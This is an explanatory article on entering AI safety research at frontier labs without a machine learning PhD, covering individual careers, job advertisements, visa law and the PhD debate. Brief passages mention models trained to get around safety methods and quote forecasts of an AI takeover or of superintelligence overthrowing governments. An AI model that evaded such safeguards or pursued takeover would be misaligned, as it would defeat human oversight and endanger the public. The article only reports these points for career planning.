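# Getting AI safety research jobs at frontier labs without a machine learning PhD

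## Early entrants without a PhD, 2012 to 2021

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Universities and nonprofits do some of it, but a good deal happens at frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. In the 2010s, when some of the research groups were smaller than a school class, people got these jobs without a PhD in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many people believe the labs require that degree.

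A safety researcher's daily work depends on the team. By 2017, OpenAI's safety team had found a way to train a system when nobody can specify its goal exactly. They showed people pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred answers, the robot could do one. A team at Google Brain (Google's deep learning group, which later merged into Google DeepMind) worked on images altered so slightly that a person sees no change, though an image classifier gives a different answer. Others work on interpretability, which means looking inside a trained neural network to find out how it works. Catherine Olsson, an engineer who had worked at both companies, told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that she thought "AI safety" was more like a community of people who use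 the phrase than a single field, and that the skills a newcomer needs differ enormously between its parts.

Labs tend to advertise two kinds of research job. Research scientists mainly pose research questions and design studies to answer them, while research engineers build and run the necessary software and experiments. In practice the roles overlap. Daniel Ziegler, then a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's: writing new models, running experiments on them, tuning them, and fixing bugs. The scientist also keeps up with the literature and comes up with new directions. Olsson preferred to ignore the titles and ask how much a person has of four skills: ordinary software engineering, turning machine learning ideas into working code, choosing research directions, and theory. The titles still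 matter here because the claim that researchers need a PhD could be roughly true of scientists but quite false of engineers.

A PhD takes about four to seven years, most of them spent on original research under an academic supervisor. The student gets research training, a mentor who will say when an idea is bad, a credential that strangers recognise, and usually a stipend. These normally come together, but it is possible to get them separately.

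The claim that one needs a PhD can mean at least four things: that labs refuse applications without one, that few of their research staff lack one, that applicants without one have little chance, or that doing a PhD makes someone a better researcher. Some of these can be true while others are false. A lab might have no formal degree requirement and still hire almost nobody without a doctorate, or half its research staff might lack one while it rejects 99% of applicants like them. One person's career can show that the labs that hired them didn't formally require a PhD that year, but it can't show what share of staff lack one or what chance an applicant without one has, because nobody counts the people who tried the same thing and failed.

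### Chris Olah

People cite Chris Olah's career most often. He co-founded Anthropic and helped establish interpretability as a line of research, and he has neither a PhD nor a bachelor's degree. He described his path at length in an August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*.

Olah left university to support a man facing criminal charges, not to work on AI. As a teenager in Toronto, he belonged to a community workshop called HackLab. When the G20 summit came to the city, police raided another member's home, found a hobby chemistry lab and decided that the man was making bombs. Olah, by then a first-year student, began going to the bail hearings to take notes and help the family. He took the whole next year off to attend the trial, which ended in acquittal on all charges. (The interviewer's introduction dates his departure to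 2009, but it must have been later because the summit was in June 2010.) During long lulls in the court work, he designed 3D printers and, with a friend, wrote free design software for them.

In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, a programme backed by the investor Peter Thiel that gave $100,000 to people under 20 to spend two years on their own projects. The money served as a stipend, but Olah thought the fellowship's effect on the adults in his life mattered more. They had pushed him hard to stay on the normal path, and they came round once an outside body had judged him worth funding, so for his family the fellowship stood in for a credential. He also told people, and himself, that he could go back to university after the two years.

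About a year in, Olah dropped 3D printing for machine learning. His main collaborator had left, and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had told him over dinner that the printing project did not look valuable, though it seemed a good way to build skills. (Dario Amodei, a graduate student and friend of Olah's who later led OpenAI's safety team and then Anthropic, was also at the dinner.) The larger reason was Michael Nielsen, an acquaintance in Toronto who was writing a textbook on neural networks and running a seminar to test the material, just after a striking result in 2012 had spurred new work in the field. For six months or a year, Nielsen treated Olah much like one of his own graduate students, though outside any university, and Olah credits that period with helping him mature a great deal as a researcher.

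He still had to reach people who could hire him, so he wrote to research groups he did not know and asked to visit. His emails were mostly under a page, and he might read five of a person's papers before writing to them. When Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning in Montreal, put out a call for PhD students, Olah spent about a week on a single email asking to be considered. Bengio accepted him even though he had no undergraduate degree, but Olah did not go. When a group agreed to a visit, he gave a talk on his own research, which he says produced some "very modestly interesting results". Such talks give an employer much of the evidence that a credential would, and arguably better evidence, because the listeners can ask questions and judge the answers for themselves.

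One of the talks was at Google, where Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain, offered him an internship that lasted two years. The group had about 30 people. The other interns were PhD students much older than he was, and several of his colleagues had children his age. He contributed to various projects but spent most of his time trying to understand what happened inside neural networks, which very few people were studying then. When asked whether the internship had taken the place of formal training, he said there was probably a significant element of that.

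Olah had a total of two and a half to three years of close contact with experienced researchers before he became a regular employee. That is shorter than a PhD, but it was still training. His career is good evidence that a lab could hire a researcher without a PhD, but much weaker evidence that a person can become one without this kind of training.

In those years Olah built up a track record of finished work that others could inspect, much of it explanatory. He says that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining machine learning knowledge with illustration, though he was exceptional at neither alone. His tutorial on one type of neural network has had several million readers. In 2015 he was second author of the article that launched DeepDream, a technique that produced hallucinatory pictures by adjusting an image until it strongly activated parts of a network. He later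 co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential list of research problems. He moved to OpenAI in 2018 to lead a team on interpretability, left in December 2020 and helped to start Anthropic. By then strangers assumed he had a PhD. PhD students would address him as "Dr. Olah" and ask to be his intern, which he found disheartening because he had been hoping for friends his own age.

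He found no substitute for some of what university offers. Young people make friends and form relationships much more easily on a campus, and he says he had not understood how much of this he was giving up when he left. He also spent the fellowship in Canada, away from most of the other fellows, because he did not have a US visa.

### The engineers' route of 2018

Olah's path took years and led to a job setting research directions. By 2018, people who could already program well had a quicker way in, and Ziegler and Olsson were the best-known examples.

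Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he did research on proving mathematically that a file system will never lose data. He then got into Stanford's PhD programme in machine learning with almost no experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks, partly because of a false alarm about a heart condition. He had also noticed how much catching up he had to do, and that he had no research agenda of his own that he thought would make a difference. After a couple of months off, he decided to try for a research engineering job and asked Amodei, who by then ran OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare.

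Amodei sent Ziegler a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Ziegler and a housemate worked through the list for roughly six weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide that Olsson wrote to go with the interview, they got through 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. More importantly, they rebuilt a handful of the main algorithms from scratch, spending two to ten days on each. Some of these algorithms estimate how much future score each possible action will bring and pick the highest, while others adjust the network directly so that actions that led to good scores become more likely. They tested each program on a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart,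 then moved up to Atari games like Breakout.

They learned most from debugging. In ordinary software, one can usually step through a program and find the line where it goes wrong, but a learning algorithm with a bug may simply learn badly, with no sign of which line is at fault. At one point their program kept settling too early on a narrow set of actions, although they had included a bonus for variety to prevent that. Turning the bonus up as far as it would go changed nothing, so they knew it was not connected to the learning at all. After a week, they traced the problem to a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, that failed to pass the correction signal back through one of its inputs and gave no error. Another time, they could not match the scores of OpenAI's published version of an algorithm, and found that tiny differences in how the two programs prepared the game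 images mattered more than the real bugs in their code.

Ziegler thinks this worked because it was close to the job. OpenAI's interviewers wanted to see whether he could quickly write reinforcement learning code and make it run. He received offers from OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and joined OpenAI in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer.

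Ziegler himself supplied most of the caveats to the six-week figure. He and his housemate worked 12 hours a day for part of that time, and he could afford months without a salary. His knowledge at the end was "definitely pretty shaky", he had got through the interviews despite gaps in the basics, and he expected most people to take longer. Olsson's guide gives a minimum of 200 hours of focused practice, or five weeks full-time, for someone who already knows the basics.

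Olsson had also gone to MIT. She left a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University after three years with a master's degree, having found the work solitary and slow. In the spring of 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask about jobs. As a trial task, she built an interface for one of OpenAI's tools in her afternoons and evenings, and OpenAI then hired her as a software engineer. She built game environments for training AI agents and a system for measuring their progress. She later moved to Google Brain, where she learned much of the TensorFlow she needed after she started.

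She advised others to replace the goal "learn reinforcement learning" with one they could clearly fail at, such as getting a particular algorithm to play Atari, and to send a written plan to somebody on the team they hoped to join. She guessed that most software developers could make the move if they had the time and money to retrain, though she admitted she was speculating. Her guess was about ability and didn't address how many openings there were. Ziegler also told Wiblin and Harris about capable programmers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team, found that they disliked machine learning, and gave up.

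These jobs did not formally require a doctorate. The guide lists a bachelor's degree in a technical field "or comparable experience", and enough skill to pass a Google software engineering interview. Some openings on safety teams required no machine learning at all. For research scientists, the recommended route included a PhD. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview from the same period, Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, told readers to take a degree in computer science and mathematics, publish a paper, and then find a PhD supervisor with plenty of time for them. His team was short of people with "a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience", wording that allowed for candidates without a doctorate but treated the PhD as the default.

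Credentials may still have mattered for Ziegler and Olsson, though neither had finished a PhD. Both had degrees from MIT and had won places on doctoral programmes at good universities, so admissions committees had picked them out of a large field before any lab looked at them. Ziegler said that a candidate's background has to persuade the lab that he or she is reasonably likely to be capable of the work, and that the interview decides things after that. We can't tell from these two cases whether a self-taught programmer with the same six weeks of practice would have got as far as the interview.

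### Olah's advice in 2021

Olah told 80,000 Hours that people constantly write to ask him whether they should go to university, and that for almost all of them the answer is yes. His advice is much more guarded than the interview's title, which sounds like encouragement to skip university.

Olah's reason has more to do with motivation than talent. Working alone takes the self-discipline to keep going when nobody sets deadlines, and he thinks many people lack it. Asked to summarise an essay on the subject from his website, he said people are likely to do well with a year or more on their own if they can support themselves and have already carried out a large project, in software, science or something similar, purely because they wanted to. He added that many of the Thiel fellows he saw thrive had done such projects, and that some had finished a degree before they turned 20, which makes those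 fellows poor examples of succeeding without one. When the interviewer asked whether the path was only for the exceptionally talented, Olah guessed that self-motivation mattered most, but said he did not feel qualified to speak for people very different from himself.

He thought a person choosing between a PhD and a job at an industry lab should compare the particular groups on offer and ask where they would learn most from the people around them. Quite often that would be the PhD, but for some people it would be the lab. This advice assumes the person has an offer from each.

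His advice on learning to do research also depends on other people. He divides the skill into taste, which is judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and technique, which is carrying them out. Taste is slow to develop alone because it may take a whole project to learn that an idea was poor, so he suggests listing possible problems and having a mentor score each from one to ten. For technique, he recommends sitting beside someone good and programming together. Neither exercise is much use to someone who knows no researchers, which may be the main difficulty with learning alone.

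Olah did not think he was unique. He mentioned Alec Radford of OpenAI, who he believed had no PhD, and said other researchers at the labs also lacked the usual credentials, though he did not say how many. He recalled that a university had once encouraged him to apply for a professorship, and he took this as a sign that people in machine learning cared more about results than about where someone had studied.

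He also acknowledged that it was easier to get in when he did, because the field was much smaller and growing very fast for its size. In a group of 30, the person who decides on an internship may well be in the room when the candidate gives a talk. OpenAI's safety team had about six members when Ziegler described it, and its leader could send a reading list to someone new to the field. Personal connections, such as Olsson's with Brockman and Olah's with Nielsen, also counted for more. Few applicants had the standard training, so employers had little to gain by insisting on it. Olsson remarked in 2018 that undergraduates who had specialised in machine learning were only beginning to graduate, so nearly everyone already working in it had come from another field and had gaps in their knowledge.

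Luck also mattered. Olsson said that if she had quit her PhD in a different year, OpenAI would not have been hiring people like her.

A week before the career interview, the same 80,000 Hours podcast released *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Near the end, Olah described whom Anthropic, which then had 17 people, wanted to hire. Its most urgent vacancies were two engineering jobs and one in security, and he wanted to correct the assumption that engineers matter less than researchers. Researchers were looking after the company's computing cluster themselves, without the special skills for it, and he reckoned that an engineer who made it 10% more reliable would be worth as much as a gift of millions of dollars. He named Tom Brown, lead author of the paper on the language model GPT-3 and "really primarily an engineer", as one of the most effective people he knew.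 Anthropic advertised for researchers and engineers separately, but Olah said it really wanted an "ML generalist", someone happy to do whichever kind of work would move the research forward. One of the two engineering jobs involved fitting very large models onto the cluster. For that job, experience with distributed systems and efficient use of hardware mattered more than knowledge of machine learning, some of which he expected the new hire to pick up after arriving.

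## What lab hiring pages have asked for since 2021

Three months after Olah described Anthropic's vacancies, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) said that any programmer who could write a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine learning library should apply to Anthropic, the safety teams at DeepMind or OpenAI, or one of a few smaller groups. It set no degree requirement.

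Anthropic also recruited people from outside machine learning. Its *Resident* advertisement, online by April 2024, offered 6 to 12 months of research with a mentor and the prospect of a permanent job afterwards. People without a PhD could apply, but all applicants needed Python, linear algebra and calculus, enough self-study to program the basic parts of a neural network, and significant experience in research or software. The strongest candidates would have expertise in another technical field, which they could show through published research or earlier software work.

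### Anthropic's careers page

Anthropic also advises all technical applicants on its careers page. In the July 2025 version, *Join the team making AI safe*, the company wrote, "We do not require PhDs or previous ML experience". About half of its technical staff had "a PhD of some sort", about half had worked in machine learning before, and several had never gone to college. Some roles did require machine learning experience, and the company told applicants who were unsure to ask their recruiter.

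The version online in November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, no longer has the sentence about requirements. Anthropic now tells applicants that it cares about what they can do, not where they learned it. The two halves are still there, though "a PhD of some sort" has become "PhDs", and the "several" colleagues who never went to college have become "plenty". Anthropic shortened much of the page, so the missing sentence is poor evidence of a stricter policy. Still, the new wording commits the company to less. The old sentence ruled out a formal requirement, whereas an employer that cares most about ability can still use degrees to decide whom to interview.

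In both versions, Anthropic advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé. It also advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers. In 2025 it explained that this was because the candidates it interviewed tended to have a lot of either engineering or research experience, with few in between, and it had designed its interviews around that split. A good programmer who applies as a researcher may therefore face an interview meant for someone with years of research experience, and do worse than they would in an engineering interview.

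According to Anthropic, the choice matters much less after the interview. Engineers do a lot of research, researchers do a lot of engineering, and engineers have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else. In the 2025 text, Anthropic added that everyone it hired for either kind of work had the title "Member of Technical Staff". It also said that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, who in machine learning is usually the person who did most of the work.

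This is good evidence that engineers at Anthropic do more than support the researchers. It is much weaker evidence about what degrees they hold, because an engineer may well have a PhD in physics. A paper's first author may also have carried out someone else's idea, so we can't tell how many engineers set research directions.

### Staff shares and an applicant's odds

The 50% figure means that half the technical staff got in without a PhD, though PhDs are far less common among programmers generally. The figure covers doctorates in any subject and all technical staff, not just safety researchers. In an undated hiring post, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that most of its members had come from other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. Such a team could include many people with PhDs but none in machine learning.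 The share of Anthropic's safety researchers with a machine learning PhD is unknown.

If exactly half of the staff have a PhD and exactly half had machine learning experience, the share with neither could be anything from 0% to 50%. It would be 50% if the same half had both, and 0% if nobody had both.

If exactly half of Anthropic's technical staff have a PhD and exactly half have machine learning experience, then the number with neither equals the number with both. For example, if 20 out of 100 people have both, then 30 have only the PhD, 30 have only the experience, and 20 have neither. Someone with a machine learning PhD presumably counts as having machine learning experience, and so has both. Anthropic's technical staff should therefore include at least as many people with neither as people with a machine learning PhD, though this is only approximate because Anthropic says "about half".

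BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, an outside summary of 1,680 résumés, puts the share of engineers with PhDs much lower, at 13.7%. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's "about half". For half of all technical staff to have PhDs, Anthropic would need at least 1,200 or so other technical staff, all with doctorates. Perhaps Anthropic has not updated its figure as it has grown, or the résumés leave out some degrees. BestHub is the weaker source, and its figure covers engineers in general, so it can't show what share of safety researchers have PhDs. The summary does suggest that other credentials are common, since about a quarter of these engineers had studied at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT or Carnegie Mellon.

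Even an exact share would not give an applicant's odds, because it leaves out everyone the company turned down. Suppose a lab hired 100 people, 50 of them with PhDs. If 1,000 of its applicants had PhDs and 9,000 did not, it hired 5% of the PhD holders and about 0.6% of the rest. If 5,000 of each applied, it hired 1% of each group. Anthropic's careers page doesn't give applicant numbers, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

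Unequal success rates would not show that the degree made the difference, either. Suppose the invented lab hides everyone's education from its interviewers and makes an offer to every applicant who shows a fixed level of ability. PhD holders might still succeed at nine times the rate of other applicants because more of them had spent years running experiments. An applicant without a PhD whose work was as good as theirs would then have the same chance as they did, and 0.6% would be far too low an estimate. A lab that did favour the degree could also have equal success rates, if the only people without PhDs who applied were exceptionally strong. To find out whether the degree matters, a lab would have to compare applicants with and without PhDs whose work was equally good.

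### Required and preferred in job advertisements

It is easier to find out whether labs formally require a PhD, because their job advertisements usually list requirements separately from preferred qualifications.

Anthropic's alignment science team tests whether safety methods hold up, partly by training models to get around them. In an advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which a job board had copied by December 2025, Anthropic asked for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience on empirical AI research projects, and some familiarity with safety research. Having written research papers was only a plus, and candidates did not need "formal certifications or education credentials". The application form had an optional box for publications, but applicants had to show a track record by linking to their most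 relevant piece of work, and research taste by naming three projects they would be excited to do at Anthropic.

Further down, Anthropic still required "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience". Only the option of equivalent experience reconciles this with the line about credentials. In an earlier advertisement for research engineers, online by December 2024, Anthropic asked for at least five years in industry but set no educational minimum. By August 2025, it was including one in an advertisement for research on safeguards.

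The wording had become more flexible by April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) asked applicants for full-time jobs to have a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience. They could show their field was relevant through coursework, training or work. Someone who never went to college can meet this standard, but has to persuade Anthropic that their experience is equivalent. The minimum did not apply to Anthropic's fellows.

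Anthropic asked for more education in its advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, a job training its models that is not primarily a safety role. The list of qualifications begins with an "Advanced degree (MS or PhD)" in computer science, machine learning or a related field. But the stated minimum, lower down, is again a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. The advanced degree therefore looks like a preference, possibly a strong one, rather than a requirement.

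OpenAI doesn't mention degrees in its advertisement for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, a job training and testing AI agents so that they take fewer harmful actions. It doesn't require experience in safety or alignment, and it welcomes people who have only recently come to think the subject is important. But it wants proven strength in research engineering, machine learning engineering, quantitative research or applied work on models, along with good intuition about current frontier research, and it offers $380,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity. The job therefore suits an experienced machine learning engineer who wants to move into safety better than a self-taught newcomer.

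Google DeepMind's stated education requirements depend on the kind of job. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted in London in July, required a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, "or equivalent practical experience", plus three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. It also required experience working with research teams, but safety research and experience training large models were only preferred. In August, Google DeepMind advertised the same job in the United States at $174,000 to $253,000 plus equity. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) asked for five years of programming and listed a master's or PhD only as a preference.

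For scientists, the PhD becomes a minimum requirement. An undated Google DeepMind advertisement for a research scientist in alignment requires a PhD in a technical field "or equivalent practical experience". It lists a doctorate in machine learning, computer science, statistics, computational neuroscience, mathematics or physics as an advantage, so machine learning is only one of several welcome subjects. Leike used similar wording for his DeepMind team around 2018.

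The most demanding of these advertisements is Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), for a job making the company's Gemini models safer after their initial training. It too accepts practical experience in place of a PhD, but applicants must also have six years' experience in machine learning and language modelling and at least one publication in a machine learning or AI conference or journal. Google DeepMind accepts no alternative to the publication, even from applicants with a PhD.

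None of these labs formally requires a PhD without accepting an alternative, even for scientists. The advertisements do not define "equivalent", so the usefulness of the alternative depends on what recruiters accept. For an engineer, a few years in a software job may be enough. Experience equivalent to a PhD presumably means several years of research, which is hard to get without already having a research job.

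### Degrees and US visas

For applicants who need a US work visa, a degree can matter more under immigration law than it does to the lab. Anthropic sponsors visas for eligible roles, but warns in its job advertisements that it cannot do so successfully for every role and candidate.

The usual visa for specialised work is the H-1B, and both the job and the worker have to qualify. The job must normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specialised subject, or its equivalent. According to Temple University's *Specialty Occupation*, an employer can establish this by showing that it normally requires a degree or its equivalent for the position. If the job does not need a specialised degree, the government will deny the petition even when the worker has one. A lab that told applicants education was irrelevant would weaken its petitions, which may be one reason for Anthropic's bachelor's-or-equivalent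 line. This is a guess, since Anthropic gives no reason in the advertisements.

An H-1B worker does not strictly need a degree. According to the law firm MyAttorneyUSA, a person can qualify with a US bachelor's degree or higher, an equivalent foreign degree, a state licence to practise the occupation, or a combination of education, training and increasingly responsible work that amounts to a degree. People who take the last route also need recognition of their expertise. Evaluators often count three years of specialised work as one year of college, so twelve years of work could replace a four-year degree, according to LexisNexis (2015). Someone who left university after two years would need about six. Boundless, an immigration services company, cautions that the immigration agency does not automatically accept this formula. A talented 22-year-old who never went to college could get an offer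 from a lab and still have little chance of an H-1B.

A US master's degree or PhD also improves the chance of getting an H-1B work visa. Most companies have to enter a lottery for a limited number of places each year, and some places are set aside for people with advanced degrees from US universities.

The cost of an H-1B is also in dispute. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 charge for workers who need to get an H-1B visa abroad. A judge blocked it, and on 24 July 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the judge's order (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid...*). The administration still extended the policy for another year in September 2026. According to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), the charge does not apply to people who switch to an H-1B while already in the United States, which favours foreigners who studied there over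 those who taught themselves at home.

In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security separately proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition that goes through the lottery, including those for people with advanced degrees (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*).

The O-1 visa depends on achievement instead. BAL, an immigration law firm, says it is for people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science who are nationally or internationally recognized for it. In January 2025 the immigration agency added examples of evidence that people in AI can submit, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability*. A researcher with well-known papers and no degree may have a better case for an O-1 than for an H-1B, but most people applying for their first research job have not had time to become well known.

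## The case for a PhD, and the replies to it

A PhD could still be the best training for research, even if labs accept "equivalent practical experience" instead. In his essay *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (14 March 2024), Adam Gleave argued that it often is. Gleave had finished a PhD in AI at UC Berkeley in 2022, and people in AI safety were often shocked when he told them he had enjoyed it.

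Gleave does not think most people in AI safety should do a PhD, which he calls "not the best preparation for the majority of roles". He thinks someone who wants to be a strong research contributor, working in a direction set by others, should join a great team as an engineer, because they will learn to build and run experiments faster there. He recommends the PhD to people who want to become research leads, who come up with ideas, pick the ones worth testing and decide what to do when the results come in. Leads also have to be competent programmers or mathematicians, but Gleave thinks their judgment about ideas distinguishes them, and that AI safety is short of people who have it.

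The argument is that people acquire that judgment faster with a mentor. Someone working alone has to test an idea to find out whether it is any good, which can easily take six months. An experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising the idea is, and explain why. A student who brings a new idea to a meeting every week would get feedback on about 250 ideas over five years, compared with about ten for someone who learns only from finished projects.

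Unlike a finished project, though, a mentor's verdict only predicts the result. If the mentor has poor taste, the student learns poor taste from all 250 verdicts. To avoid this, Gleave recommends that students learn to predict the judgments of as many good researchers as possible, including postdocs and senior students, and he congratulates those who end up disagreeing with their supervisor.

The numbers also depend on the research area. Gleave admits that working without a mentor may be only a small disadvantage in mechanistic interpretability, because experiments there give quick results. Olah made his name in that area, as did Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team on the subject with only an undergraduate degree. Two of the best-known leads without a PhD therefore come from the area where Gleave's argument is weakest. Faster experiments in other areas would weaken it further. If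 AI coding agents cut a six-month test to one month, a person working alone would see 60 outcomes in five years, and the mentored student's advantage would fall from 25:1 to about 4:1.

A lab manager could judge an idea a week as well as a professor could, so this is an argument for mentoring, and it supports the PhD only if good mentoring is hard to get elsewhere. Gleave thinks it is. He estimates that most people need at least an hour every other week, and believes few researchers are both able to teach this skill and willing to give a newcomer that much time. A commenter on the essay disagreed, pointing out that MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, kept adding good mentors. Another replied that fellows get those mentors only for a limited time, and that research taste probably takes years to develop.

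### Autonomy and who becomes a lead

Gleave also values the freedom of a PhD. Students have a more or less guaranteed income for three to five years, which is enough time to try two or more ambitious ideas, and a hands-off supervisor will let them work on almost anything. The pressure to publish also teaches them to explain their work to machine learning researchers outside AI safety. At a lab, senior people often set the agenda, and managers may give engineers little chance to explore their own ideas. Gleave sees the same problem at safety nonprofits, where the staff are often too junior to be good mentors.

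Some commenters had seen labs work differently. One had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers with little mentorship. They had since spent substantial time on their own research directions, with advice from a manager and many colleagues, but they called their case "quite unusual" and warned others against generalising from it. Another commenter thought that five years as a research engineer taught research skills at least as well as most PhDs, though perhaps not at DeepMind. If so, the choice of team may matter as much as the choice between a lab and a university.

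Gleave also had the impression that most research leads at the labs have PhDs. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, current in August 2026, says the "vast majority of research leads have a PhD." It calls a PhD "practically the default" for people who want to lead, but adds that contributors can become leads without one and that some large labs barely distinguish the two roles. Neither source gives a count, and a count would not show that the training helped people become leads. Careers advisers have long told would-be leads to get a PhD, and Google DeepMind asks its research scientists for one or the equivalent, so most leads would probably have PhDs even if the training added nothing.

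An older count covers all research staff at three safety nonprofits, not only the leads. A forum commenter checked websites and LinkedIn profiles and found that one in eight researchers at Redwood Research had started a PhD, as had five of 11 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half of those at the Alignment Research Center. These figures include people who dropped out. The commenter was replying to a report on a group of safety researchers, almost all of whom had at least started a PhD, and warned that the shares at these three organisations might be unusually low. The count shows that safety research was open to people who had never begun a PhD, but the groups were tiny and none was a frontier lab.

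### Bad methods, able students and uneven supervisors

The sharpest criticism of the essay came from a commenter who thought many PhDs make people worse at research. The commenter wrote that students learn bad methods and learn to write to sound clever rather than to explain clearly, and that some have incentives to commit fraud. They thought "almost any other job" would be better preparation unless the supervisor does honest, clear and high-quality work.

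Gleave accepted much of this. Some academic groups do put publication above everything else, and he advised applicants to read a supervisor's work closely and ask the students hard questions before accepting a place. But he thought students learn important habits even under a mediocre supervisor. They compare a new method with a baseline, usually a simpler or existing method, to see whether it is any better. They repeat each experiment with different random starting points, because a neural network may do well once by luck, and they report confidence intervals, which show how much the result could vary by chance. Gleave said these practices were "remarkably often missing" from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

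That complaint about the research is fair, but it is a weak argument for a five-year degree. A careful colleague could teach all three habits in a few weeks, and by Gleave's wording, close mentoring works as well as a PhD.

He also said that most people he had seen do PhDs under flawed supervisors became fine researchers, though he acknowledged that the admission process might explain much of this. According to 80,000 Hours, getting into one of the top 20 machine learning programmes probably takes a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. People who can do that before starting a PhD might have become good researchers without one. Separating the effect of training from that of selection would require following people who won places but did not take them up. Olah did this, and Ziegler came close, leaving Stanford after two weeks. Both did well, but they are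 known because they did well, so their cases can't show how much the training matters.

People who have done PhDs disagree about the training too. In the forum exchange *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, one participant was about 95% confident that a PhD at Berkeley would improve a new graduate's taste at least slightly. That is a low bar, since spending the same five years in a good research job would presumably improve it too. Another, who had started a PhD, found it much less useful than expected. It had taught them to understand one topic deeply and to keep working when nobody could help, but they thought people could learn most of this elsewhere "with less suffering", and recommended applying for research jobs in industry first.

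Gleave calls the mental health of graduate students "notoriously bad" and says the quality of supervision varies greatly. He thinks much of the strain comes from learning to do open-ended research, where feedback is slow wherever one works. His impression is that independent researchers and people at some safety nonprofits may be no better off, but he says mental health is often better in more structured jobs. He therefore advises people at high risk of mental health problems to choose a programme and supervisor very carefully, and says they may want to consider something else.

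A PhD may also have little to do with AI safety. Gleave says it trains people to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. He suggests making up for this with safety conferences, internships and reading groups. A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience estimated that students usually spend under 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes, and thought that anyone whose PhD was not in AI safety would waste most of the five years.

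### Five years against the forecasts of late 2026

In late 2026, the most serious objection to a PhD is the time it takes, which Gleave raised himself. He estimated that becoming a research lead typically takes around five years, which "looks unattractive" to anyone who expects transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society) sooner than that. If transformative AI is ten years away, the new lead would still have about five years to contribute.

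A commenter objected to how people reason from such dates. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years may think it could come in nine years or in one, so perhaps they should start research straight away. Another commenter replied that research need not be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, it might be worth doing even if it halved the time they had for research.

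Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how much a PhD improves later work. Suppose a PhD takes five years, produces nothing useful along the way and multiplies the value of each later year by *m*. If transformative AI is *T* years away, the person with the PhD contributes *m*(*T* − 5) and the person who starts at once contributes *T*. The PhD leads to a larger total contribution when *T* is greater than 5*m*/(*m* − 1). That threshold is 7.5 years if the PhD triples the value of the work, 10 years if it doubles it, and 15 years if it adds half. If transformative AI arrives within five years, starting at once is better however large the multiplier is.

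Useful research during the PhD lowers the threshold. If each of the five years is worth half a year of direct work, and the PhD still triples the value of later work, it falls from 7.5 years to 6.25. If students do safety research as valuable as direct work from the first day, they lose nothing by delaying direct work.

Many forecasts are now shorter than any of these thresholds. Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His estimate, reported days later in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development down.

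In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. On this forecast, someone who applies for a PhD now would be in the first months of it when AI overtakes human researchers, and someone who does a one-year fellowship would also have little time to use it.

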